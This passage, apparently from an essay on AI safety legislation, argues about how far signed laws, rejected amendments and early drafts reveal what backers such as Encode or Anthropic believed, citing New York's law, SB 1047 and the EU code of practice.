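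| Legal text: the laws mainly impose technical measures | The wording of each provision | A great deal, although legislators and governors also shaped the wording |

A signed law is poor evidence of what its supporters believed, because they may have wanted something else. For example, the lack of audits in New York's law is no evidence of what Encode wanted. Officials' beliefs are even harder to infer, since people like Paul Christiano and the chairs of the EU code were carrying out tasks that others had set.

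Bargaining is better evidence of what people believe when someone turns down an offer, as happened when SB 1047 went forward with only some of Anthropic's amendments. An early draft is also better evidence than a final one, but only slightly, because experienced campaigners leave out whatever they think will never pass.

The claim about legal text doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The EU code's safety chapter would still consist mostly of technical and mixed commitments even if everyone who worked on the code was privately devoted to public accountability.
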